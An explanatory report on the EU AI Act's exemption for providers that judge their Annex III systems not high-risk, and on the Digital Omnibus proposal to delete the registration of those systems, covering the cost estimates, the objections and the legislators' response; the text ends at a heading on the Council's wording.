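# The EU Digital Omnibus and the registration of AI systems that providers judge not high-risk

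## How a provider exempts its own system, and what registration adds

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A company may decide that its own product is not high-risk, even if the product is meant for a sensitive use such as recruitment or credit scoring, but it must register the product in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed deleting this registration duty as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, refused. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, keeps the duty but removes two items from the information a company must enter.

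Under the Act, a "provider" is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer with a recruitment tool. The provider makes the decision described here and must do so before the first sale or use.

### Annex III and the way out of it

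Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, and Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its provider intends it for one of them. The provider must then meet requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight, and show that the system conforms to them before selling it. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

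Article 6(3) contains the exemption. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an Annex III system is not high-risk where it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies where the system meets any one of four conditions. The provider must intend the system:

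- (a) to perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) to improve the result of a human activity that somebody has already completed;
- (c) to detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it; or
- (d) to perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to one of the Annex III uses.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour.

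No authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider applies the conditions to its own product and may start selling once it has written down its reasoning and registered.

The text does not make it obvious whether a system must pass the general test, which concerns risk, as well as meet one of the four conditions, which concern its task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that meeting one condition is enough and that the provider makes no separate assessment of risk, even if certain risks remain. But the Commission also wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the wording on not materially influencing the outcome. The provider therefore still has to consider how far its system's output influences a decision about a person.

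### How narrowly the Commission reads the conditions

Typical narrow procedural tasks are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that processes visa files. It can scan each file, convert the scans into text, put items into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", mark exact duplicates and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, labels them "useful" or "less useful", ranks them by merit or suggests how credible the applicant is.

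The European Commission points out that the legislators chose the word "improve" over "review" in condition (b). A tool may polish a finished text, flag contradictions in it or link its conclusions to the evidence in the file. The tool must not produce a materially different result, and its changes should not affect the rights or the legal or economic position of the person concerned.

Condition (c) allows a more substantial role. The Act's example is a tool that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies. The tool may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, and a human may change the decision because of what the tool flagged. But the human must re-examine the elements of the original assessment, and the tool may not derive criteria from old decisions and propose a new outcome.

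Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, which come before the assessment itself. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance could qualify, because the information is general and the tool does not analyse individual cases. The Commission does not regard a tool's task as preparatory if the tool recommends an outcome for a specific case.

A provider cannot use the exemption if its system profiles anyone, even someone other than the people it helps make decisions about. In one draft example, an employer uses a system to find inconsistencies in its hiring decisions, which could fit condition (c). But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it profiles them and cannot be exempted. Grouping people by age, sex or height, without any prediction or judgement about them, is not necessarily profiling.

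A provider cannot exempt a high-risk system by having a human sign off on its output, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider also cannot exempt a product by splitting it into modules that each look harmless. The European Commission treats the modules as one system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals, and it takes the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions.

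These readings are provisional because the guidelines still appear to be a draft. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) was still waiting for the final text after the amending law appeared in late July. In September the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page of its AI Act help desk, still referred to the "draft Guidelines". A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), gives the end of 2026 as the planned date of adoption. Even the final version will not bind the courts, but the Act requires authorities to use the guidelines when they review an exemption.

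### The written assessment and the database entry

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and to give the document to national authorities if they ask. The article does not prescribe a form for the document. The European Commission wants it to cover the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which conditions apply and why, and why the system does not count as profiling anyone. Article 6(4) does not give deployers or the public a right to see the assessment.

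The registration duty leaves a trace of the decision outside the company. Under Article 49(2), which the European Commission's *Article 49* page reproduces, the provider must register itself and the exempted system in the EU database before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. As the legislators enacted it in 2024, Section B of *Annex VIII* required the provider to enter nine items and keep them up to date:

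1. its name, address and contact details;
2. the same details for anyone who submits the information on its behalf;
3. the same details for its authorised representative, if it has one (a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for the provider);
4. the system's trade name, and any further reference that allows others to identify and trace it;
5. a description of the system's intended purpose;
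6. the condition or conditions of Article 6(3) on which the provider relies;
7. a short summary of the grounds on which it considers the system not high-risk;
8. the system's status, for example on the market, in service or recalled;
9. the member states in which the system has been on sale, in service or otherwise available.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks items 7 and 9 as deleted. Item 7 was the only part of the entry that required the provider to give reasons. Item 6 can be just a reference to a paragraph of the Act.

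The entry for an exempted system was always much shorter than the one for a high-risk system. For a high-risk system, Section A of the same annex also requires a description of how the system operates and the data it uses, a copy of the EU declaration of conformity (the provider's formal statement that the system meets the requirements) and, in most cases, the instructions for use.

Most of the database is public. The main exception is for biometric and other systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Under Article 49(4), providers register these in a secure, non-public section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can access. Article 49(4) evidently covers exempted systems too, since it refers expressly to registrations under Article 49(2) and to Section B, even though it describes the systems as "high-risk".

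Providers of exempted police and border systems also register less information. Article 49(4) has always left out items 6 and 7, so even an authority with access to the restricted section must request the written assessment to learn the condition and the grounds for the exemption. The European Commission's consolidated text still lists item 9 among those these providers must fill in, although that item no longer exists.

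High-risk systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers rather than the EU database, but Article 49(2) makes no such exception for systems that providers have exempted. As worded, it would require a provider to register an exempted tool for a water supplier in the public database, even though a high-risk tool for the same supplier would not appear there.

### Why registration came with the exemption

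The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, had no such exemption and treated every system for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council's position of December 2022 exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament, in June 2023, wanted Annex III systems to count as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that judged that its system posed no such risk would have had to send a reasoned notification to a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

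The negotiations between the institutions in the second half of 2023 produced the four conditions and dropped the notification. The provider must instead write an assessment and register the system. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies both duties on grounds of traceability and transparency. It is fair to see them as a substitute for the check before sale that Parliament had wanted, although the recital does not describe them that way. The procedure for challenging an exemption probably dates from the same talks, because it appears in Algolia's *Article 65a*, part of a searchable copy of the provisional agreement, and drafters use numbers like "65a" for articles they insert into an existing text.

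### How an authority can challenge an exemption

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems on the market, supervise exempted systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it against the conditions of Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into line with the Act and may set a deadline. If people also use the system in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must then correct every copy it has made available in the EU. If it fails to do so in time, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

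The last paragraph of Article 80 links this procedure to registration. Authorities carrying out checks are to take into account "in particular information stored in the EU database". Without the database, an authority could still demand any provider's written assessment, but it would first have to know that the system existed and that its provider had claimed an exemption. The European Commission also encourages deployers to look up a system in the database before buying it.

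### Penalties for a wrong exemption and for a missing registration

Under Article 80, a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the high-risk requirements faces a fine. A provider that misclassifies a system by mistake faces a fine only if it fails to bring the system into compliance by the authority's deadline.

Article 80 refers to Article 99 of the Act for the amounts of fines, without naming a tier. The tier that fits covers breaches of a provider's obligations under Article 16, which include meeting the high-risk requirements. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, since the 2026 amendments, somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, some of which develop systems themselves.

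The €15 million ceiling does not cover a provider that is right about the exemption but fails to register. *Chapter XII* applies the ceiling to breaches of Article 16, but the registration duty mentioned there is the one for high-risk systems, in Article 49(1). None of the provisions subject to the ceiling includes the duty for exempted systems, in Article 49(2). The failure to register therefore falls under the general rule in Article 99(1), under which member states set penalties for infringements of the Act. The 2026 amendments made this rule somewhat firmer, and it now covers "any infringement" and explicitly mentions administrative fines. National law still determines the size of the fine, which may vary from country to country.

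Short of a fine, authorities can order a provider under Article 83 to complete a missing registration. The article's stronger measures, such as withdrawal from the market, refer only to high-risk systems. If an unregistered system turns out to have been high-risk, its provider has also missed the registration under Article 49(1), and the higher ceiling on fines applies.

Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request has its own tier of fines, up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. These fines would apply to a doctored assessment that a provider hands over under Article 6(4), but not obviously to a misleading database entry, since nobody requested the entry.

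### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells a tool that copies degrees, employers and dates from CVs into standard fields in a database that recruiters can search. Point 4(a) of Annex III lists recruitment, so the tool is high-risk unless the provider can exempt it. The European Commission's draft examples for employment include an almost identical tool, which the Commission accepts as exempt because its function is clearly limited and has no material impact on who gets the job. (The example describes a narrow procedural task, which falls under condition (a), but cites condition (d), on preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake.) The tool processes personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so the rule against exempting systems that profile people does not apply.

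The provider of this tool can sell it after writing its assessment and registering. Under the current list, a visitor to the database would find the company's contact details, the product's name, a description of its purpose, a reference to Article 6(3)(a) and the words "on the market". The high-risk obligations apply to neither the provider nor the employers who buy the tool.

A competitor sells a tool that compares each CV with the job description, gives every applicant a score and shows the recruiter a "top 5". The Commission's draft classes such a tool as high-risk. Recruiters may overrule the ranking, but it is a primary input to their decision, and it could rank women or applicants with disabilities lower. Scoring people's suitability from their personal data would probably also count as profiling, which rules out the exemption by itself. The provider must meet all the high-risk requirements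 and fill in the longer entry under Section A. A public authority that uses the tool to hire staff must also register that use.

Other cases are harder to classify. In another of the European Commission's draft examples, recruiters give a tool criteria such as years of experience, and it searches CV databases and returns a shortlist. That tool is high-risk, yet a recruiter who types the same criteria into the exempted CV database also gets a list of names. The draft does not explain the difference. Presumably it depends on whether the recruiter or the software does the selecting, in which case the exempted database would become high-risk once its provider started to order search results by "best match". Common terms do not clarify the distinction either. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a standard example of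 a high-risk system. Of the items that remain in Section B, only the description of the intended purpose could alert an authority to a ranking feature, and the provider writes that description itself.

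## What the Commission proposed to delete, and what it expected to save

The registration duty for exempted systems appears in three places in the AI Act, so the Commission needed three amendments to end it. In Article 1 of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal of 19 November 2025, they are:

- point 6, which rewrites Article 6(4) without the sentence that makes a provider relying on the exemption subject to registration;
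- point 14, which deletes Article 49(2), the duty itself; and
- point 32, which deletes Section B of Annex VIII, the list of what the provider must enter.

The rewritten Article 6(4) kept the written assessment and the national authorities' right to ask for it. The Commission also did not change the four conditions for the exemption, the rule on profiling or the authorities' power to overturn an exemption. Providers of high-risk systems would still have registered them, but the database would have contained no exempted systems.

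The Commission did not propose to amend Article 49(4), on police and border systems, which would still have referred to Article 49(2) and Section B after both were deleted. It also left Article 80 unchanged, under which authorities are to use the database when they check exempted systems, although the database would have had no entries for those systems.

### The argument in recital 9

In recital 9 of the proposal, the Commission argues that systems that meet the terms of Article 6(3) do not pose a significant risk of harm, so making providers register them would be "a disproportionate compliance burden". It adds that the written assessment remains. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), an analysis published with the proposal, gives the same justification in a single sentence. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation given to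 officials from the member states two days later, describes the burden as "not justified for AI systems that are not high-risk".

This argument is reasonable for systems that providers have exempted correctly. A tool that only removes duplicate files is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a public entry for it may never be useful. But when a provider registers a system, only the provider has decided that it is harmless. The proposal's explanatory memorandum is more exact about this than the slide, since it refers to systems that "the provider has concluded" are not high-risk. If the provider is wrong, the system may well pose a significant risk, and the premise of Recital 9 fails. The recital does not discuss wrong exemptions, although they are the main reason for an authority to look at the entries.

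The memorandum also illustrates the exemption with its mildest cases, which are "narrow or procedural" tasks and preparatory tasks. Tools that check people's finished decisions for anomalies can also qualify, but the memorandum does not mention them.

### Who asked for the change

The Commission says the request came from its call for evidence, an open invitation to comment that ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025. The call drew 512 responses, 63% of them from companies and business associations. The Commission's staff document reports that "stakeholders" expressed concern about the administrative burden of registering exempted systems, but does not say who they were or how many. They were probably businesses, since it also reports that NGOs, trade unions and citizens warned against weakening the Act.

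Registration does not seem to have been a prominent complaint. The staff document's annex summarises the responses on AI over more than a page and does not mention it. The main topics in that summary are the timetable for the high-risk rules, unclear definitions and the overlap with data protection law. The Commission also met ten business representatives and two civil society organisations, surveyed companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, and consulted a panel of small businesses. The summaries of these consultations mention worries about missing technical standards, vague rules and the cost of training staff, but not about registering exempted systems. Some participants at the meeting put the cost of compliance at €100,000 or more for each high-risk system.

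Industry bodies welcomed the proposed deletion. In *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that represents more than 56,000 businesses, sees an "inconsistency" in a law that accepts that a system is not high-risk but still makes the provider register it. The telecoms association Connect Europe also supported the change, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

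DIGITALEUROPE went further than the Commission and asked legislators to delete Articles 49 and 71, which would have ended registration for high-risk systems too and abolished the database. Authorities would have relied on providers' documentation and their own supervisory powers. The association cited the administrative burden, but it also argued that a central collection of sensitive AI uses, part of it public, would attract malicious actors, and that the separate national registers for critical infrastructure would be unevenly protected.

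The security argument is somewhat persuasive for high-risk systems, whose entries are long and detailed. It is much weaker for exempted systems, whose short entries are mostly details that a company would put on its own website. Exempted police and border systems, for which even these details could be sensitive, are registered in the restricted section anyway.

### How the Commission arrived at €148,500

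The European Commission estimated that the deletion would save businesses up to €148,500 a year in the whole of the EU. Its staff document sets out the calculation:

1. The EU has about 1.65 million enterprises with ten or more employees, and 13.5% of them use AI. That makes 222,750 companies.
2. A third of these are assumed to develop AI as well: 74,250.
3. Between 5% and 15% of AI applications are assumed to be high-risk. The Commission takes the middle value, 10%, as a proxy for the share of companies affected: 7,425.
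4. At most 20% of those systems are assumed to qualify for the exemption: 1,485 companies.
5. Each company spends 2.5 hours on registration at €40 an hour, or €100.
6. 1,485 × €100 = €148,500.

The 2.5 hours cover reading the requirements, registering the company and uploading the information on each of its systems. The hourly rate is the 2020 labour cost for the information sector, €37.19, rounded up. The time is short because, as the staff document notes, the provider already has the information. The written assessment is harder work, and the Commission did not propose to abolish it.

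The Jacques Delors Centre cites savings of €100 per company and €148,500 in total, which match the staff document. The €100 is an average per company, not per system. The Commission never estimates how many exempted systems there are. It applies the 20% to systems and then treats the result as a number of companies, which is valid only if each company has about one system to register.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The staff document gives no source for the shares in steps 2 and 4. It calls the 222,750 companies an upper limit, but that figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which presumably include many AI start-ups, and providers outside the EU that sell into it. These omissions make the estimate too low. On the other hand, the Commission counts the whole sum as an annual saving, although a company registers itself and each system only once. Keeping an entry up to date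 also takes time, but probably less than 2.5 hours a year.

None of this is likely to make the saving large. The staff document calculates how meeting an EU target for 75% of enterprises to use AI by 2030 would change its estimate for staff training, but not its estimate for registration. Doing the same for registration would raise the saving to about €825,000 a year. Even if all 222,750 companies that use AI today had to register, the cost at €100 each would be about €22 million.

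*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called the deletion a relief for "a vast number of businesses". That is hard to reconcile with 1,485 companies, which is one in 150 of those that use AI by the Commission's count. The firm may still be right, since nobody knows how many providers will use the exemption. But a higher number would also mean that more systems disappeared from the database, so it would not by itself strengthen the case for deletion.

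### A very small part of the total

The Commission expected the whole AI proposal to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The staff document breaks this down into five measures:

| Measure | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI | €222.75 million |
| The high-risk rules start later, when standards are ready | €68 million to €204 million |
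| The Commission's AI Office takes over the supervision of some systems from national authorities | €3.7 million |
| Small mid-caps get some of the privileges of smaller companies | €2.5 million |
| Providers no longer register exempted systems | €148,500 |

Ending registration accounts for 0.05% of the lower estimate of total savings and 0.03% of the higher one. The next smallest item is about 17 times as large. At the lower end, the five rows add up to €297.1 million, about €100,000 less than the stated total of €297.2 million. That difference is two thirds of what the Commission expected to save by ending registration.

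The Jacques Delors Centre objects that the Commission's staff document counts the small saving for companies but not the burdens the change might place on others. Authorities might have to spend more on finding systems that should have been treated as high-risk, and consumers might find it harder to learn which systems are in use. The think tank points out that the Commission's own guidance on law-making calls for assessing benefits and indirect costs as well as estimating savings.

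The think tank does not estimate these costs, but the staff document's rates give an idea of the scale. The Commission assumes that national officials cost €30 an hour and work eight hours a day. At that rate, €148,500 pays for 4,950 hours of work, or about 23 working days a year in each of the 27 member states. If the missing entries had created more work for the authorities than that, the public expense would have exceeded the saving to business. They might not have, because some authorities may hardly use the database and handling its entries also takes time. But because the expected saving was so small, the Commission could not safely assume that the costs were negligible.

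### Why there was no impact assessment

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the amendments, though it normally does so for major proposals to compare several options and their effects. In its explanatory memorandum, it called the amendments "technical in nature" and said they served to implement rules that politicians had already agreed. It saw no policy options that an assessment could meaningfully compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter which systems the Act covers or the substantive requirements for them.

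AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejects this account in its *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). It argues that the Commission used a fast procedure meant for minor corrections to make far-reaching changes, without the evidence and wide consultation that EU law requires, and that the courts could annul the result. It lists the end of registration among the changes it considers harmful. The Jacques Delors Centre is more cautious in its legal argument. It reads the case law to mean that the EU's Court of Justice does not always insist on a formal impact assessment, but that legislators must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. Both bodies direct much of their criticism at a parallel proposal on data protection law, which affects individual rights more directly, so their warnings about annulment are less convincing for the registration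 duty on its own.

The Commission was right that the deletion would not have moved any system into or out of the high-risk category, and in that sense it was "technical". But it would have removed the registration duty, which was a rule that legislators had agreed on. They had introduced the duty together with the exemption, and the proposal would have kept only the exemption.

This history also left a gap in the evidence. The European Commission says its staff document builds in many cases on the original 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. That assessment accompanied a proposal with no exemption, and so with no exempted systems to register. In the staff document, the Commission acknowledges a similar gap for the duty to train staff, which the legislators also added later, but not for registration. The document's section on wider effects covers what a later start for the high-risk rules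 would mean for fundamental rights, but not the effects of losing the database entries.

The Commission could have compared deletion with other options, such as a shorter form, registration only for certain areas of Annex III, or a restricted register open to authorities alone. The legislators eventually chose a version of the shorter form.

Some supporters of the deletion were also unhappy with the procedure, but for a different reason. The Commission had put its amendments in the same proposal as the postponement of the high-risk rules, and the postponement had to become law before 2 August 2026. DIGITALEUROPE complained that this forced Parliament and Council to choose "urgency over quality", and asked for a separate, faster law on the postponement. It hoped that legislators would use the extra time to cut more of the Act. Opponents of the deletion, including the 60 signatories of a joint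 letter described in EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, wanted legislators to leave Article 49(2) as it was.

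## The objections: public visibility and enforcement

An early objection came from two data protection bodies that the Commission had consulted. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU institutions handle personal data. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* of 20 January 2026 supported the aim of easing administrative burdens but recommended keeping the registration duty.

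Three weeks later, 52 organisations and eight individuals asked for the same in a letter to members of Parliament, national governments and two commissioners. Access Now published the letter as *A call to EU legislators*. The signatories include digital rights groups, the consumer organisation BEUC, a federation of public service unions and Norway's equality ombud. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, presented the letter on 11 February, two days before Parliament's deadline for amendments.

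### Whether authorities would know whom to ask

The Commission's case relied on the written assessment, which authorities could still have requested. The EDPB and EDPS consider this insufficient without registration. An authority learns from an entry that an exempted system exists, and may then request the assessment and, if necessary, take action. Because providers must register before the first sale, the authority can also react early. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by EDRi and eight other organisations, likewise argues that without registration, authorities would not necessarily know which providers had exempted themselves, so their right to request documents would be much less useful.

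Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, would have had a similar problem. Under the 2024 Act they could request compliance documents directly from providers and deployers. The Commission proposed that they go through the market surveillance authority instead. The two data protection bodies wanted clearer rules for such requests, and thought these would be even more useful if the registration duty disappeared and less information was public.

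The letter's signatories add that authorities would have no overview of exemptions. They give the hypothetical example of 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another. Such a gap could mean that providers or authorities read the four conditions differently, but without a register nobody would notice it. Written assessments in company files can't replace a register, because an authority would have to collect them all before it could count them.

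The best reply is that authorities have other sources, including complaints, press reports and companies' own websites. An authority interested in recruitment software could write to the best-known vendors and ask for any assessments under Article 6(4). This would work for widely advertised products, but less well for a tool that a small firm built for one town's benefits office. Enforcement would have been possible without registration, but slower and more dependent on complaints.

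Neither the data protection bodies nor the letter's signatories mention another drawback of relying on the assessment alone. The provider keeps the document, so an authority may be unable to tell whether the provider wrote it before the first sale or after the authority asked for it. An entry in the Commission's database is harder to backdate, and it commits the provider to a particular condition for exemption. An authority can also easily prove that an entry is missing, but it has to evaluate the system to show that an exemption is wrong.

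### The incentive to claim an exemption

The EDPB and EDPS expected the deletion to encourage providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". The letter's signatories called this a "perverse incentive".

The rules on fines make the argument stronger than either group shows. An honest mistake brings no fine if the provider corrects it in time, and until an authority steps in, the provider saves the whole cost of compliance, which some participants in the Commission's consultations put at €100,000 or more per high-risk system. Suppose a provider expects an authority to accept its error as honest, so that discovery would only mean spending the €100,000 after all. A wrong exemption then saves it €90,000 on average if the chance of discovery is 10%, and €50,000 if the chance is 50%. This leaves out the trouble of correcting a product that customers already use, and the fine if the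 authority decides that the provider acted deliberately. But a higher chance of discovery makes a wrong exemption less profitable, and registration presumably raises that chance. The data protection bodies also mention the risk to a provider's reputation.

Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Registration also does not block an easier way to evade the rules, which is for a provider to decide that its product falls outside Annex III. The provider then needs neither a written assessment nor an entry. A vendor of recruitment software could hardly claim this, but the limits of some other uses are less clear, and a registration duty might lead a few providers with doubtful cases to claim it. Some customers might also mistake an entry in an official database for official approval, which would help a provider that had wrongly exempted its system.

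The argument is more convincing for careless providers than for dishonest ones. The data protection bodies point out that people already interpret the exemption differently and that wrong assessments are a risk, citing a 2025 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. A company may check a claim more carefully if it has to make it publicly under its own name.

Some evidence for this comes from the Netherlands, which has had a national register of government algorithms since 2022. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that, in a study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), registering an algorithm made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. But the AI Act's written assessment should prompt similar reflection on its own, so it is unclear how much registration would add.

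### What outsiders could see

According to the EDPB and EDPS, besides helping the authorities, registration lets the public learn why a provider considers its system not high-risk. It also lets deployers look into an exempted system before they decide to use it, and manage its risks afterwards. The letter's signatories add that without registration, civil society organisations would not know who had claimed an exemption, and people affected by a system would lack the information to challenge its exemption.

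A rejected job applicant would probably get little from the database. Each entry names the provider and the product but not the deployers, so she would have to find out elsewhere which software the employer used. If she had the product's name, she could learn from the entry that the provider claimed an exemption and under which condition, and then complain to an authority.

Researchers and journalists stand to gain more. They could compare the registered purpose of every exempted recruitment tool with how the company advertises it, and publish or report any contradictions. They would have no other public record to work from. A company may describe a product in detail on its website, but it has little reason to mention that the product would be high-risk without the exemption.

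Deployers are in a better position, since they can demand the written assessment as a condition of buying. A large bank or a ministry could probably insist on it, but a school or a small employer might not think to ask, or might be too small a customer to get an answer.

The data protection bodies somewhat overstate what the public could see. They refer in their opinion to "public disclosure of the assessment", but the database was only meant to hold a short summary of the grounds. The legislators later removed that summary too, so this part of the opinion supports the old entry better than the present one. The public scrutiny argument also does not apply to exempted police and border systems, which are registered in the restricted section. For those systems, the case for registration depends on how useful it is to the authorities.

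### Providers that classify their systems correctly

The letter's signatories also argue that responsible providers in high-risk areas will be "undercut in the market" if some companies can exempt themselves unseen. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking applicants has to pay for testing, documentation and human oversight. A rival that wrongly exempts a similar tool avoids these costs and can charge less. EDRi adds that the deletion would undermine legal certainty, but does not explain how.

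Industry sees the fairness problem differently, as DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about an "inconsistency" shows. A harmless product appears in what the Act calls the EU database for high-risk AI systems, so a customer could easily think it is high-risk. A provider that ignores the exemption rules may also ignore the registration duty, so the paperwork falls mainly on companies that try to comply.

The Commission estimates that this paperwork costs about €100, which is little compared with the cost of competing against a company that skips the high-risk requirements. Competitors may also be best able to use the database, because they know the market and the products and have a commercial reason to report a wrong exemption. They would often know about a rival's product anyway, but they could see from the database which condition the rival relies on, or that it has no entry and so has not properly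 claimed an exemption.

The critics' weakest argument is the one about legal certainty. Registration does not confirm an exemption, so it does not help a provider learn whether its reading of Article 6(3) is right. Many entries together might eventually show how other companies read the conditions, but they would show little if they did not include reasons.

### The reasons members of Parliament gave

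Members of Parliament put few of their reasons in writing. The main text is a committee report by the European Parliament (2026), drafted by Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group. The report rewrites recital 9, the paragraph in which the Commission had justified the deletion, and calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The new recital covers enforcement and public scrutiny, but not the incentive to wrongly claim exemptions or competition between providers.

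The rewritten recital keeps much of the Commission's reasoning, including that systems which meet the conditions are not high-risk, that the provider must document its assessment and that authorities may request the document. Unlike the Commission, the committees evidently concluded that the assessment, though useful, does not replace registration. They also wanted a shorter entry, to make the duty "more proportionate". They wrote that this would not undermine the Act's protection, but did not explain why the public could do without the provider's grounds for judging a system not high-risk.

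The report's explanatory statement does not mention registration among the main issues. In separate opinions, Parliament's culture and legal affairs committees both wanted to remove recital 9, and the culture committee rejected all three of the Commission's deletions. Neither committee gave a reason. The lack of explanation may reflect how the report was written. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, the original draft contained only what Kokalari and McNamara could agree on, and negotiators for other political groups then proposed amendments.

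### What a register can do when providers write the entries

The objections depend on somebody being able to learn something useful from an entry, which the provider writes without any outside check. The vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants could describe its purpose as "helping recruiters organise applications" and claim that this is a narrow procedural task. Its entry would look like the entry for a tool that only copies CVs into a database. An authority could find both products and request both assessments, but could not tell from the entries which exemption was wrong.

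Nobody could yet test how providers fill in the EU database when Peljto and colleagues carried out their audit of German registers in early 2026, because the database was not publicly available. They examined two existing platforms instead:

- *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (MaKI, "marketplace of AI opportunities") covers AI in public administration. It started in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it had 115, plus 205 at various stages of planning or decommissioning.
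- *Plattform Lernende Systeme* (PLS, "learning systems platform") is a government-funded platform for research and industry, with 1,305 AI projects.

The researchers made checklists from the requirements in a German AI register proposal, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had published in 2025 and which called for a national register. They then looked for each item on the public pages of both platforms and marked it "yes", "no", "partially" or, where an outsider could not tell, "no access". They grouped the results under the proposal's goals, such as transparency and public oversight.

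Both platforms did reasonably well on basic information, such as a system's purpose and the institution responsible for it, but much worse on risk. PLS publishes no risk classification or risk assessment. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. Its fields for fundamental rights impact assessments were not consistently filled in.

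The quality of the entries was also doubtful. The PLS input form marked some fields as required but accepted any text in them. MaKI's field for the "AI method" mixed methods with areas of application. Visitors could comment on each platform as a whole, but had no clear way to comment on a particular entry or report an error in it. The researchers found no systems listed from Germany's federal criminal police or federal police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

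The audit has limits as evidence about the AI Act. Both platforms are voluntary, and neither is mainly meant for public scrutiny. MaKI mostly helps public bodies share solutions, and PLS promotes innovation. The audit's checklists are based on an ambitious proposal from a group that also signed the February letter, and every item counts equally, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing impact assessment. Registration in the EU database is a legal duty, which should improve coverage, although some providers will probably fail to register.

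The pattern in the German entries may still carry over. Those entries gave names and purposes but often left out anything about risk. Under the 2026 amendments, an entry for an exempted system consists almost entirely of the kind of information the German entries did include. Providers may therefore complete their entries well enough for an authority to use them as a list of systems to check, but the entries would be much less useful to a researcher judging whether an exemption is justified.

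Even a complete register helps only if people read it. In the Dutch study that Peljto and colleagues cite, supervisory authorities and civil society groups said the information in the register was of limited use to them. Only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and more than half of the municipalities had registered nothing. In earlier research, Cath and Jansen (2022) found that Amsterdam and Helsinki had listed mostly uncontroversial tools in their registers and left out sensitive ones, such as those for detecting welfare fraud. Cath and Jansen warned that a register can create a false impression of oversight.

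These registers recorded what governments chose to disclose about themselves. The EU database differs in one way that supports the critics of the deletion, because under Article 80 market surveillance authorities are to take its entries into account when they carry out checks. The Act sets no frequency for these checks, and an authority with few staff may request only a handful of assessments a year.

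## What Parliament, Council and the trilogue decided

Parliament and the Council had each rejected the deletion before their negotiators first met on 26 March 2026. Both had instead settled on the same shorter entry and justified it in the same words.

### The Council's wording

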